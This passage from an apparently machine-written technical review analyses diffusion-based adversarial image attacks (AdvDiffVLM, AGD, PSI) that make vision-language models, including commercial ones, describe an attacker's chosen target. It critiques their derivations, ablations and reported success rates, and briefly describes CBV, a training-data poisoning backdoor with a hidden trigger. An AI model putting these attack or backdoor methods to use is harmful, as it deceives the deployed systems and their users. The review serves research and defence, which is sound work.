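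Repeating the process makes the mask less effective at preserving the photograph. From the second pass on, the mask restores squares from the previous pass's output instead of the photograph. That output already carries some of the target, so changes can accumulate. After one pass, the LPIPS distance from the source was 0.24 with the mask and 0.27 without it. After ten passes with the mask, it was 0.29, so the extra passes increased the distance by more than the mask had reduced it.

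### Does the derivation hold?

Guo and colleagues present the update as a consequence of Bayes' rule. Write $u$ for the current picture $x_t$, $v$ for the next, slightly cleaner picture $x_{t-1}$ and $c$ for the target caption. Guo and colleagues start from the probability of $v$ given $u$ and $c$, and take the gradient of its logarithm with respect to $u$. The noising process does not depend on the caption, so two terms cancel and leave

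$$\nabla_u\log p(v\mid u,c)\approx\nabla_u\log p(v\mid u)-\nabla_u\log p(c\mid u).$$

They then replace the first term on the right with the diffusion model's score, $-\epsilon_\theta/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, and obtain

$$\text{score}=-\left(\frac{\epsilon_\theta(u)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}+\nabla_u\log p(c\mid u)\right).$$

Standard guidance adds the gradient of $\log p(c\mid u)$ to the score, but this formula subtracts it, which would push the picture away from the target.

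The minus sign seems to come from differentiating with respect to the wrong variable. A sampler that has to choose $v$ needs to know how the probability changes as $v$ changes, while $u$ stays fixed. For that purpose $p(c\mid u)$ is a constant and drops out, which leaves a plus sign:

$$\nabla_v\log p(v\mid u,c)=\nabla_v\log p(v\mid u)+\nabla_v\log p(c\mid v).$$

The derivation has a second flaw, in the replacement step. With $u$ as the variable, Bayes' rule gives

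$$\nabla_u\log p(v\mid u)=\nabla_u\log p(u\mid v)-\nabla_u\log p(u).$$

The score $\nabla_u\log p(u)$ therefore also carries a minus sign. Guo and colleagues used a plus sign instead, which gave the score and the caption gradient opposite signs, whereas they have the same sign in standard guidance.

The pseudocode gives a third version. It defines the score without the leading minus sign, as $\epsilon_\theta/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}+s\,g$, and then sets the next picture equal to $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ times that score. Taken literally, this builds the next picture from noise and gradient alone, with no term for the current picture itself. The line is probably meant to convert the score back into a noise prediction, which the DDIM sampler then uses. The three versions compare as follows.

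| Version | Noise prediction passed to the sampler |
|---|---|
| Standard guidance | $\epsilon_\theta-s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,g$ |
| Equation in the preprint | $\epsilon_\theta+s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,g$ |
| Pseudocode in the preprint | $-\epsilon_\theta-s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,g$ |

The equation has the wrong sign on the gradient, and the pseudocode has the wrong sign on the predicted noise. A sampler that followed the pseudocode would make the picture noisier at every step.

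The experiments almost certainly used neither version, since the victim models do describe the target. The errors are in the preprint's formulas and may not be in the released code or in the version that Guo and colleagues published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2025. They matter mainly to people who implement the method from the preprint or rely on its derivation to explain why the method works. The usual guidance argument already justifies the method.

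The later paper *CBV* (2026) adapts the method to poison the training data of VLMs, so that a hidden trigger makes the trained model answer "dog" for people. Its derivation has the same minus sign, but its pseudocode adds the similarity gradient to the score, as standard guidance does. With 5% of the training images altered this way, four VLMs gave the attacker's word on 84% to 88% of triggered pictures in a captioning test. This is indirect evidence that adding the gradient, instead of subtracting it, puts the target's features into a picture. *CBV* also computes the CLIP similarity on an estimate of the finished picture instead of a half-noisy one.

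Guo and colleagues make one more theoretical claim, about AdvDiffuser. AdvDiffuser adds its gradient to the partly denoised picture, and they argue that changing the score instead keeps the denoising from weakening the attack. With a DDIM sampler, however, the two come to much the same thing. Each step computes

$$x_{t-1}=a_t\,x_t+b_t\,\hat\epsilon,\qquad a_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}/\bar\alpha_t},\quad b_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}-a_t\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t},$$

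and $b_t$ is negative. Subtracting a multiple of $g$ from $\hat\epsilon$ is therefore the same as taking the ordinary step and then adding a smaller multiple of $g$ to the picture. The next step can remove part of that addition, just as it can with AdvDiffuser. AdvDiffVLM does differ in other ways: it starts from the noised photograph instead of pure noise, it computes one gradient per step where AdvDiffuser runs an inner loop, and it lets the whole picture change.

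### Which parts of the method matter

The early version of the paper has the most detailed ablation results, which are for a single pass. An attack counted as successful if the victim's description included the target caption's main object. The first row uses only ViT-B/32 as the surrogate.

| Variant, one pass | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | Img2LLM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One encoder | 1% | 2% | 6% | 3% | not reported |
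| Four encoders, equal weights | 34% | 31% | 53% | 20% | 0.18 |
| Four encoders, adaptive weights | 50% | 46% | 70% | 28% | 0.24 |
| Adaptive weights, no mask | 55% | 50% | 73% | 32% | 0.27 |

The number of encoders matters most. With one encoder, the attack succeeded on 95% of pictures against UniDiffuser, which contains that encoder, but almost never transferred to models with other encoders. Looking natural is evidently not enough to make a diffusion-generated picture transfer.

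A separate test in the final preprint supports this. It measured how close the victims' answers came to the target sentence when each attack used only one surrogate. AdvDiffVLM scored 0.528 on BLIP-2 and 0.579 on LLaVA. The norm-bounded attack SIA, which averages its gradient over randomly transformed copies of the picture, scored slightly higher, 0.533 and 0.592. Guo and colleagues explain that the gradient from a single encoder is a poor estimate of the one the attack needs. With all four encoders, AdvDiffVLM scored 0.644 and 0.721.

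Adaptive weights raised the success rate by 8 to 17 percentage points over equal weights. They also changed the pictures more, with an LPIPS of 0.24 against 0.18, so the gain could come from better weighting, the larger change, or both. A run with equal weights and stronger guidance, matched for LPIPS, would show whether the weighting itself helps.

The mask lowered the success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points and reduced LPIPS from 0.27 to 0.24. Guo and colleagues show pictures made without the mask, in which the target's features are plainly visible.

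Guo and colleagues varied the remaining settings one at a time. Stronger guidance, deeper noising and a looser clip on the gradient each made the victim models' answers more like the target and the pictures less like the source. Larger mask squares had the opposite effect. No setting improved both, so they chose the published values by trial as a compromise.

They chose these settings by testing on UniDiffuser, BLIP-2, LLaVA and Img2LLM, which are also victims in their main comparison. In a strict transfer attack, the attacker cannot try settings on the victim, so the results on these four open models may be slightly optimistic. Using a few shared settings for 1,000 pictures leaves little room for overfitting, though, and they did not tune on the commercial models they attacked.

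### Running time

AdvDiffVLM took 139 seconds to make each picture on an A100 graphics card, or about 14 seconds per pass. SIA-CWA, the norm-bounded attack with the highest success rates in the comparison, took 732 seconds. Five other norm-bounded attacks that also average over transformed copies took between 483 and 1,225 seconds. AdvDiffVLM was 3.5 to 8.8 times as fast as these six, slightly below the "5x to 10x" speedup that Guo and colleagues report.

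Most of the difference in speed comes from the number of gradients. The six slower attacks ran for 300 iterations and averaged over 20 transformed copies of the picture in each, for a total of 6,000 copies. AdvDiffVLM needs one gradient per denoising step and no copies. Guo and colleagues count 200 iterations for its ten passes, but ten passes of 40 steps each (a fifth of 200) would make 400.

Three simpler norm-bounded attacks, which combine the encoders but use no transformed copies, were faster than AdvDiffVLM, taking 69 to 125 seconds. However, they succeeded on at most about 5% of pictures against BLIP-2. In the early version of the paper, a shorter run of AdvDiffVLM with three passes took 42 seconds and succeeded on 58%.

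## How do later methods add the target while keeping the original picture?

AdvDiffVLM redraws the photograph's fine detail, and its mask no longer restores the original after the first pass. Two later methods instead record noise that would let the diffusion model reconstruct the photograph, then nudge the model toward the target image.

*Adversarial-Guided Diffusion for Multimodal LLM Attacks* (Xia, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces AGD, which adds the target only in the last five denoising steps. *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Yao, Zhu and Zhang, 2026) introduces Progressive Semantic Infusion (PSI), which spreads the target over about 200 steps. Both methods run on Stable Diffusion, so they denoise compressed latents, although both papers give formulas as if the methods denoised the picture itself.

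### Recording a route back to the photograph

The recording technique comes from image editing. Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli (2023), in *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space*, wanted to change a real photograph by changing a text prompt, for example turning a yellow cat into a yellow dog, without disturbing the layout. DDIM inversion, which ACA and DiffAttack use, stores the photograph in one starting noise and regenerates it only approximately. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues worked instead with the sampler of Ho and colleagues, known as DDPM, which adds a little noise at every step:

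$$x_{t-1}=\mu_t(x_t)+\sigma_t\,n_t .$$

Here $\mu_t(x_t)$ is the network's estimate of the slightly cleaner picture, and $n_t$ is normally random. Someone who chooses $n_t$ can send the sampler anywhere. So take any sequence of pictures that runs from heavy noise $x_T$ down to the photograph $x_0$, and solve for the noise that each step needs:

$$n_t=\frac{x_{t-1}-\mu_t(x_t)}{\sigma_t}.$$

A sampler that starts at $x_T$ and uses these values with the same prompt and settings passes through the whole sequence and ends at the photograph, up to rounding error. The method has to store one noise array per step instead of a single starting noise.

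Many sequences would work, but most are useless for editing. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues build theirs by adding noise to the photograph separately for each step,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,e_t ,$$

with a fresh, independent $e_t$ every time. Ordinary noising adds noise bit by bit, so neighbouring pictures share most of it. With independent draws the neighbours are much further apart, and $n_t$ has to cover the gap. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues with 100 sampling steps, a perfect noise predictor would give recorded noise about four times as large as usual at a fifth of the way up. These large values don't throw the sampler off course, because consecutive ones partly cancel: $e_{t-1}$ enters $n_t$ with a plus sign and $n_{t-1}$ with a minus sign.

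Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues describe the photograph as more strongly "imprinted" on this noise. When they shifted all the noise arrays of a 256 by 256 picture sideways by up to 16 pixels, the picture moved with only minor damage, but shifting ordinary DDPM noise destroyed its structure. They also used their noise in place of DDIM inversion in an existing editing method. The edits matched the requested animal just as often (88%), and the LPIPS distance from the source fell from 0.35 to 0.27.

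A line of algebra shows why this suits an attacker. Suppose the attacker adds a small push $p_t$ at each step, and write $x'_t$ for the attacked picture and $x_t$ for the recorded one. Substituting the recorded noise into the sampler gives

$$x'_{t-1}=x_{t-1}+\big[\mu_t(x'_t)-\mu_t(x_t)\big]+p_t .$$

Each step restores the recorded version of the source image and keeps the attack only as a difference from it. Without pushes toward the target, that difference is zero and the process returns the photograph unchanged. With pushes, the difference passes through the network at each step, and the network tends to remove whatever resembles noise and keep whatever resembles picture content.

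An exact DDIM inversion would obey the same equation, with DDIM's own update in place of $\mu_t$. DDPM inversion accumulates no error, and for small steps DDPM subtracts about twice as much predicted noise as DDIM, so it erases noise-like differences faster. The recorded noise keeps the picture near the source, but neither sampler limits how large the difference can grow.

### AGD: five steps at the end

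AGD uses 100 denoising steps. BLIP-2 captions the source image to provide the diffusion model's prompt, and a text-to-image model illustrates the target sentence. AGD then denoises from step 100 to step 5 with the recorded noise and no attack signal. Because the recorded noise reproduces the source image exactly, these 95 steps should not alter its content, and the result at step 5 is the source image with a little noise. On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the weights at step 5 would be about 0.99 for the source image and 0.17 for the noise.

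The attack happens in the remaining five steps. Xia and colleagues begin with the noise that would turn the target image into the current picture, which by the score formula is

$$\epsilon^{\text{tar}}=-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid x_{\text{tar}}).$$

They then replace both pictures inside the probability with their CLIP features, scaled to length 1. Expanding the Gaussian shows that the result is ordinary CLIP guidance,

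$$\epsilon^{\text{tar}}=-\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\nabla\cos\big(\phi(x_t),\phi(x_{\text{tar}})\big),$$

which is the signal that AdvDiffVLM uses, here with the minus sign that standard guidance requires.

One such gradient is unreliable, so AGD rehearses before each real step. It makes a scratch copy of the current picture, denoises the copy, measures its gradient toward the target, and repeats this $N=50$ times. A running average $\bar\epsilon$, the momentum, collects the gradients:

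$$\bar\epsilon\leftarrow\lambda\,\bar\epsilon+(1-\lambda)\,\epsilon^{\text{tar}},\qquad \lambda=0.9 .$$

With this setting, the ten most recent gradients carry about 65% of the weight. AGD then discards the scratch copy and uses only the sign of the average to change the noise prediction for the real step:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t)+\gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar\epsilon),\qquad \gamma=6 .$$

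Using only the gradient's sign makes every push equally strong, however weak the gradient. A push of 6 is large next to the predicted noise, whose typical size is about 1, but the sampler gives the prediction little weight this late in the process. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the weight would be about 0.05, so each step would move every latent value by roughly 0.3. Five pushes in the same direction would still add up to a large change. Xia and colleagues include a cap on the largest pixel change in their problem statement, but no step enforces it, so the finished pictures have to be measured to see how close they stay to the originals.

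On BLIP-2, raising the number of rehearsal steps $N$ from 1 to 50 increased the success rate from 38.9% to 89.4% and lowered LPIPS from 0.142 to 0.093. Attack strength and closeness to the source usually trade off, as they did for every setting of AdvDiffVLM, but here both improved. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the inner loop finding a better direction without making the push larger. This is plausible, since taking the sign fixes the size of the push. However, going from 1 to 50 also raises the number of gradients per picture from 5 to 250, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of momentum from that of extra computation.

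A larger $\gamma$ made the attack stronger and the pictures worse. Starting the attack earlier than step 5 also made it stronger, but Xia and colleagues chose step 5 as a compromise between strength and visibility.

In the pseudocode's inner loop, the first round averages in a target gradient that is computed only at the end of that round. If the experiments had followed this literally, runs with $N=1$ would have had no attack signal. They succeeded on 38.9% of pictures, so the experiments must have used something different.

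### Does noise at all frequencies protect the signal?

Xia and colleagues also give a reason why AGD should survive defences. An image's low frequencies hold its broad shapes and colours, while its high frequencies hold edges and fine texture. A low-pass filter, such as a blur, removes the high frequencies. They cite *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025), which found that ordinary adversarial perturbations damage an image more at higher frequencies, and conclude that a low-pass filter removes much of a conventional attack.

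Diffusion noise, by contrast, has equal power at every frequency. AGD puts the target into the noise, so the target should be present at every frequency too. The noisy picture $x_t$ is a weighted sum of a clean picture and noise, and a linear filter acts on each part separately. A low-pass filter would therefore leave the low-frequency noise in place, along with much of the target.

The argument is only heuristic. Equal power across frequencies is a property of the model's own noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$. AGD adds a separate term derived from a CLIP gradient, and adding that term to white noise does not make the term white. Its spectrum has to be measured. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier analysis that places the surrogate-specific part of such gradients mostly in the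 high frequencies. Its own norm-bounded attack weakens those frequencies before each update. AGD takes the sign of its averaged gradient, which changes the spectrum again.

The other weak point is that a defender receives only the finished picture, not $x_t$. By then the sampler has subtracted the noise and the nonlinear decoder has turned the latent into pixels, so the split into a clean part and a noise part no longer applies.

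The timing of AGD's signal does not support the argument. *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (Falck, Pandeva and colleagues, 2025) shows that the noise is equally strong at all frequencies, while natural pictures are far weaker at the high ones. This explains why generation runs from coarse to fine, and by the final five steps the network is mainly filling in detail. Any low-frequency part of AGD's signal would have to come from the CLIP gradient, because the diffusion model adds little at low frequencies that late.

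Xia and colleagues do not report the spectrum of their perturbations. Against five defences, including JPEG compression and purification, AGD usually kept more of its success than its competitors did. None of the five is a plain low-pass filter, so the result is compatible with the frequency explanation but does not confirm it.

Measurements on related attacks suggest that filtering can still weaken an adversarial signal passed through a diffusion model. *StyleAT* (2026), a study of face recognition, examined DiffPrivate, which alters faces through a diffusion model's latent. Frequencies up to about 30 contained 90% of the energy of DiffPrivate's changes, compared with frequencies up to about 15 for an attack built on an older type of image generator. Simple filters such as JPEG raised recognition accuracy under DiffPrivate by up to 31.5 percentage points, and by at most 6 under the other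 attack.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, reached a similar view on image classifiers. They found that changing a whole diffusion latent adds fragile high-frequency artefacts, so they changed only the latent's low frequencies. Across four purification defences, their attack's success rate fell by about 6 percentage points on average, less than half the drop of any other diffusion-based attack in the comparison. Their attack also differs from the others in other ways, so the restriction to low frequencies may not explain the whole gap.

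The premise about conventional attacks is also weaker for VLMs than it sounds. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested norm-bounded attacks on 400 samples with a bound of 8/255. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time when confined to low frequencies, 82% when confined to high frequencies and 81% when free to use any frequency. An attacker who expects a blur can evidently put a norm-bounded change into the low frequencies without using a diffusion model.

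### PSI: a joint objective

Yao and colleagues start from the question of why an image that matches the target on a surrogate so often fails on the victim. Both models learned from large collections of natural pictures, so they should agree on natural pictures and may disagree elsewhere. An adversarial image should therefore match the target on the surrogate $F$ and also be a probable natural picture. They write this as a product,

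$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}}=p_F(f_{\text{tar}}\mid x_{\text{adv}})\cdot p_D(x_{\text{adv}}),$$

where $f_{\text{tar}}$ stands for the target image's features and $p_D$ for the distribution of natural pictures. Nobody can compute $p_D$ directly, but taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of $\log p_D$ is the score that a diffusion model supplies. Each denoising step thus raises the naturalness term, and a CLIP gradient raises the alignment term.

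This objective doesn't include the source image. A natural photograph of the target would score best, so the objective on its own would lead to the target image. The recorded noise and the small size of its pushes keep PSI closer to the source. When Yao and colleagues left out the recorded noise, the pictures drifted further from their sources.

To support the link between naturalness and transfer, Yao and colleagues grouped the results of earlier attacks by a score from PRO, a method for detecting unusual inputs. PRO measures how confident a classifier remains after a tiny worst-case change to the picture. The attacks succeeded on GPT-5 14.7% of the time in the lowest-scoring group, 36.2% in the middle group and 52.3% in the highest. The trend fits the theory, but the attacks also differ in how they crop and match pictures, and a classifier's stability is only a stand-in for naturalness.

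### One PSI step

PSI inverts the source image only 20% of the way, like AdvDiffVLM, and then denoises with the recorded noise. At each step it compares one region of the current picture, $a_t$, with one region of the target image, $r_t$, on three CLIP encoders. The update is

$$x_{t-1}=\mu_t(x_t)+\sigma_t n_t+\gamma\,\mathrm{Clip}\big(\nabla\cos(F(a_t),F(r_t)),\,\delta\big).$$

PSI computes the gradient at the network's estimate $\mu_t(x_t)$, and the gradient is zero outside the chosen region. With $\delta=0.0025$ and $\gamma=20$, one step can change any value by at most 0.05. PSI computes one gradient per step, whereas AGD computes 50 at each of its five steps.

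The target region grows as the denoising proceeds. SAM, a model that outlines the objects in a picture, finds a salient object in the target image, and PSI starts with the box around it. It then widens the box steadily until it covers the whole image:

$$r_t=\mathrm{Interpolation}\big(o_t,\;x_{\text{tar}},\;1-t/t^*\big),$$

where $o_t$ is the object's box and $t^*$ the step at which denoising starts. If the target image is 500 pixels wide and the box runs from pixel 100 to pixel 300, the region halfway through runs from pixel 50 to pixel 400.

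PSI establishes the main object first and adds the surroundings later because CLIP features become muddled when a picture contains many objects. Yao and colleagues tested this with M-Attack, a norm-bounded attack that matches random crops. M-Attack succeeded against GPT-5 on 81.4% of pictures when the target was a crop of the main object, and on 73.8% when it was the full image.

PSI draws four random regions of the current picture, each with a scale between 0.4 and 0.9, and keeps the one whose CLIP features are closest to the target region. This adds the target's content where the photograph already resembles it. In one example, PSI altered a photograph of shoes so that the model saw a giraffe. The amplified change showed giraffe-like markings on the surface of the shoes, while M-Attack's pattern also spread over the background. After 100 steps, similarity to the full target image was 0.75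 with this selection and 0.67 with a random region. After 200 steps, it was 0.82 and 0.79.

Removing the changing regions entirely reduced PSI's success more than any other ablation. The size of the regions matters little, since changing the minimum scale from 0.4 to 0.2 or 0.6 shifted success on GPT-5 by at most about 3 percentage points.

### Why spread the perturbation over many steps?

Yao and colleagues support the many small pushes with a short proof sketch. Let $|\delta_t|$ be the size of the push at step $t$, $a_t$ its effect on alignment in the finished picture, and $w_t$ its cost in naturalness. For small pushes they approximate

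$$\Delta_{\text{align}}\approx\sum_t a_t|\delta_t|,\qquad \Delta_{\text{nat}}\approx\sum_t w_t|\delta_t|^2 .$$

The cost is quadratic because they assume that the picture sits near a peak of naturalness, where a small move in any direction costs almost nothing at first. Now fix the total alignment gain at $S$ and look for the cheapest way to reach it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$S^2=\Big(\sum_t \frac{a_t}{\sqrt{w_t}}\cdot\sqrt{w_t}\,|\delta_t|\Big)^2\le\Big(\sum_t\frac{a_t^2}{w_t}\Big)\Big(\sum_t w_t|\delta_t|^2\Big),$$

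so the cost is at least $S^2/\sum_t(a_t^2/w_t)$. It reaches that minimum only when $|\delta_t|$ is proportional to $a_t/w_t$. Putting everything into one step $\tau$ costs $S^2w_\tau/a_\tau^2$, which is higher whenever some other step also has an effect on alignment.

From this, Yao and colleagues conclude that pushes spread *uniformly* over the steps beat a single push. The proof doesn't support that. It shows that the best allocation beats a single push, and the best allocation is uniform only if $a_t/w_t$ is the same at every step. Suppose a run has just two steps with equal costs, $w_A=w_B=1$, but a push at step B has three times the effect: $a_A=1$ and $a_B=3$. To gain 10 units of alignment, the options are:

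| Allocation | Push at A | Push at B | Naturalness cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to $a_t/w_t$ | 1 | 3 | 10.0 |
| Everything at B | 0 | 3.33 | 11.1 |
| Uniform | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Everything at A | 10 | 0 | 100.0 |

Here the uniform allocation is worse than a single push at the better step. Which case applies to a real diffusion model depends on $a_t$ and $w_t$, which Yao and colleagues do not estimate. PSI's pushes also aren't uniform, since the clip sets only a maximum.

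The approximation also assumes that the pushes are independent, because it adds up their squares. If 200 pushes all moved the same pixels in the same direction, and the network repaired nothing in between, the result would be the same as one push 200 times as large, and just as unnatural. Spreading the change over many pushes helps only to the extent that the denoising steps repair the picture between pushes or the pushes point in different directions. PSI probably benefits from both, because its regions keep changing.

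The experimental evidence is more persuasive than the proof. Yao and colleagues compared PSI with a version that perturbs the latent only at the starting depth, in the manner of ACA, and matched the two for visible change:

| Where the perturbation goes in | Similarity to target on surrogate | Success on GPT-5 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One early point | 0.70 | 57.2% | 0.204 |
| Every step | 0.82 | 78.6% | 0.192 |

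Spreading the perturbation out, rather than adding it at a single point, raised the success rate by about 21 percentage points and kept images slightly closer to the source. The single-point version also reached a lower similarity on the surrogate, so it was weaker even before transfer. This is consistent with the idea that many denoising steps erase much of an early perturbation.

The comparison covers only one early point, so it doesn't rule out a single push nearer the end. It also doesn't compare uniform pushes with other ways of dividing them. The target region grows with the step number, so an attack at a single point may have lost the benefit of that growth. ACA also uses a crude approximation of the gradient. Pan and colleagues likewise inject their change at one point, step 20 of 50, but compute the exact gradient through the remaining steps. On classifiers, their attack transferred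 about 1 to 2 percentage points better than ACA with each of four surrogates, and it changed the images less (LPIPS of about 0.13 against 0.38). A better gradient might recover some of what the single-point version lost against GPT-5.

### Where PSI fails

Yao and colleagues say PSI cannot stay hidden on pictures that are mostly blank. They show a smooth source image on which the attack left visible doughnut-like shapes. GPT-5 still described the target, a Christmas tree, but a person could easily have noticed the attack. Yao and colleagues also report that the changes become more noticeable, and may fail to convey the target, whenever the source has a clear layout and an obvious subject while the target is complex or abstract.

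These failures result from how PSI chooses regions. In a photograph of shoes, one of the four candidate regions may already have a texture that can pass for an animal's coat, but in a clear sky all four are equally empty, so the target's outline has no detail to merge with.

Raising the guidance strength $\gamma$ steadily increased the share of successful attacks on MiniGPT-4 that drew no remark about tampering, but on GPT-5 that share fell once $\gamma$ became too large. Inversion depth mattered more than any other setting.

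Even successful pictures can contain scene-level mistakes. When Yao and colleagues asked commercial VLMs to look for signs of manipulation in PSI's pictures, the models often flagged unnatural relations between objects, mismatched perspective or distorted shapes. PSI also conveys mainly the core of the target, such as the kind of object, and loses details like texture and material. Yao and colleagues accept this loss to keep the change hard to see.

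## Do these images fool unseen models more often than norm-bounded ones?

The answer depends heavily on which norm-bounded attack is used for comparison. Papers also differ in their source images, surrogate models, target models and definitions of a successful attack, so only success rates from the same table are directly comparable.

### A clear lead on two of four victims

Guo and colleagues compared AdvDiffVLM with AdvDiffuser and with nine norm-bounded attacks limited to 16/255. Every attack used the same four CLIP surrogates, NeurIPS 2017 source images and 1,000 MS-COCO target captions. As in the ablations, an attack succeeded if the victim's description included the target's main object.

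| Attack | Type | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Img2LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ens (plain image matching) | Norm-bounded | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| SIA-CWA | Norm-bounded | 51.8% | 47.8% | 89.5% | 40.6% |
| AdvDiffuser | Diffusion | 10.4% | 9.6% | 27.4% | 14.8% |
| AdvDiffVLM | Diffusion | 66.7% | 58.6% | 91.2% | 43.8% |

AdvDiffVLM had the highest success rate on every victim model, but some of its leads could be due to chance. With 1,000 images per attack, the standard error of the gap on BLIP-2 (roughly how far chance alone would move it) is about 2.2 percentage points. The 14.9-point lead there is much larger than that, and the 10.8-point lead on MiniGPT-4 is also well beyond chance. (The paper's text gives the BLIP-2 gap as 10.9 points, which does not match its table.) The leads of 1.7 points on LLaVA-1.5 and 3.2 on Img2LLM are less than two standard errors.

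Guo and colleagues then tried four commercial systems with 100 images each, using SIA-CWA as the only rival.

| Victim | SIA-CWA | AdvDiffVLM | Gap (points) | Standard error of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 35% | 37% | 2 | 6.8 |
| Gemini | 12% | 17% | 5 | 5.0 |
| Copilot | 25% | 26% | 1 | 6.2 |
| ERNIE Bot | 50% | 58% | 8 | 7.0 |

For GPT-4V, the calculation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.37\times 0.63}{100}+\frac{0.35\times 0.65}{100}}\approx 0.068 .$$

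The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two attacks runs from about −11 to +15 points, so either attack could be clearly better. For a true gap of 2 points to equal two standard errors, the test would need about 4,600 images per attack.

This formula treats the two sets of images as independent. If both attacks used the same 100 image pairs, one could instead count the pairs on which only one attack worked. In the most favourable case for AdvDiffVLM, it alone would have worked on two pairs and the other attack alone on none. If the attacks were equally effective, two such pairs would both favour the same attack half the time, so even this result would be little evidence of a difference.

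AdvDiffVLM succeeded more often than the norm-bounded attack on all four commercial models, which is weak evidence of an advantage. Across the four models, it succeeded in 138 of 400 attempts, compared with 122 of 400 for the norm-bounded attack, a gap of 4 percentage points with a standard error of 3.3. These results fit an equal success rate in about a fifth of the running time better than a higher success rate.

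### What happens when the surrogate shares the victim's encoder?

Xia and colleagues also drew 1,000 target captions from MS-COCO, but took their source images from ImageNet's validation set. They report success rates without defining what counts as a success. The norm-bounded attacks they compare against include AttackVLM's image matching, from 2023, and Chain-of-Attack, a later method that adds captions to the matching.

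| Attack | Type | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, image matching | Norm-bounded | 87.9% | 76.1% | 34.1% | 24.2% |
| Chain-of-Attack | Norm-bounded | 22.6% | 35.2% | 16.2% | 12.4% |
| ACA | Diffusion | 25.9% | 31.1% | 17.1% | 4.7% |
| AdvDiffVLM | Diffusion | 66.2% | 57.4% | 36.4% | 16.4% |
| AGD | Diffusion | 89.4% | 88.0% | 41.8% | 30.5% |

In this comparison, AttackVLM, the simplest norm-bounded attack, beat AdvDiffVLM by 22 points on BLIP-2 and 19 on MiniGPT-4. AGD beat both on every victim model, although it led AttackVLM by only 1.5 points on BLIP-2.

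AttackVLM's high rates are surprising, because Ens, a similar attack that uses four CLIP encoders, reached only 0.9% on BLIP-2. The difference probably comes from the surrogate. Xia and colleagues describe the norm-bounded attacks they compare against as "gray-box", meaning the attacker knows part of the victim model, usually its image encoder. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists the components of several VLMs, and BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 use the same encoder, EVA-CLIP. An attack built on that encoder should do well on both.

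Two other results support this explanation. When Yao and colleagues ran AttackVLM on MiniGPT-4 with three CLIP surrogates, none of them EVA-CLIP, it succeeded on only 8.9% of pictures. In Xia and colleagues' results, the image-quality scores for AttackVLM and AGD differ between victims, while AdvDiffVLM has the same scores for every victim. This suggests that they made new AttackVLM and AGD pictures for each victim but reused one set of AdvDiffVLM pictures. If so, only AdvDiffVLM had to fool models it had not been fitted to, and AGD's 89.4% on BLIP-2 is weak evidence of transfer.

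Xia and colleagues' 36.4% for AdvDiffVLM on LLaVA-1.5 is also puzzling, since Guo and colleagues reported 91.2%. Xia and colleagues tested the version with 13 billion parameters rather than 7 billion, and they used different source images and possibly different success rules. However, the differences in images and rules apply to every victim model, and MiniGPT-4 also went from 7 to 13 billion parameters, yet the two papers agree to within about 1 point on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4.

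The success rule cannot explain the whole drop, because the victims' answers also became less similar to the target. On LLaVA-1.5, the CLIP similarity between answer and target sentence fell from 0.721 in the first paper to 0.562 in the second. On BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, it fell by only about 0.05, so the cause seems specific to LLaVA-1.5.

One possible explanation is the wording of the question, which Guo and colleagues varied between victims. They asked LLaVA for the "main" content of the image, which invites an answer naming one object and so suits a rule that checks for the target's main object. SIA-CWA also reached 89.5% on this victim, so the setup seems to have been easy for any strong attack. No one has tested the explanation by asking both versions the same question about the same images.

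Later tests gave results closer to the lower figure. Wang, Luo and colleagues measured a 25.4% success rate for AdvDiffVLM on a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, using GPT-4 to judge whether the answer matched the target.

### Norm-bounded attacks that match crops

The strongest norm-bounded attacks in 2024 matched whole images to the target. M-Attack, from 2025, instead crops a random part of the adversarial image at each step, enlarges it to the encoder's input size and moves its features toward those of the target. FOA, also from 2025, builds on M-Attack by comparing small patches as well as whole crops. It pairs the patches using optimal transport, which finds the matching between two sets with the smallest total difference. It also adjusts the weight of each surrogate model during the attack.

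M-Attack and FOA both keep every pixel within 16/255 of its original value. They also removed much of AdvDiffVLM's speed advantage. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 105 seconds per image for M-Attack, 113 for AdvDiffVLM and 245 for FOA.

Yao and colleagues compared PSI with both. They used source images from the NeurIPS 2017 set, real MS-COCO photographs as targets and three CLIP encoders as surrogates. The victim model described the adversarial image and the target image in 30 words each. GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of at least 0.3 counted as a success. This threshold is lenient, since GPT-4o's instructions describe ratings from 0.3 to 0.5 as a related theme that is "not highly similar".

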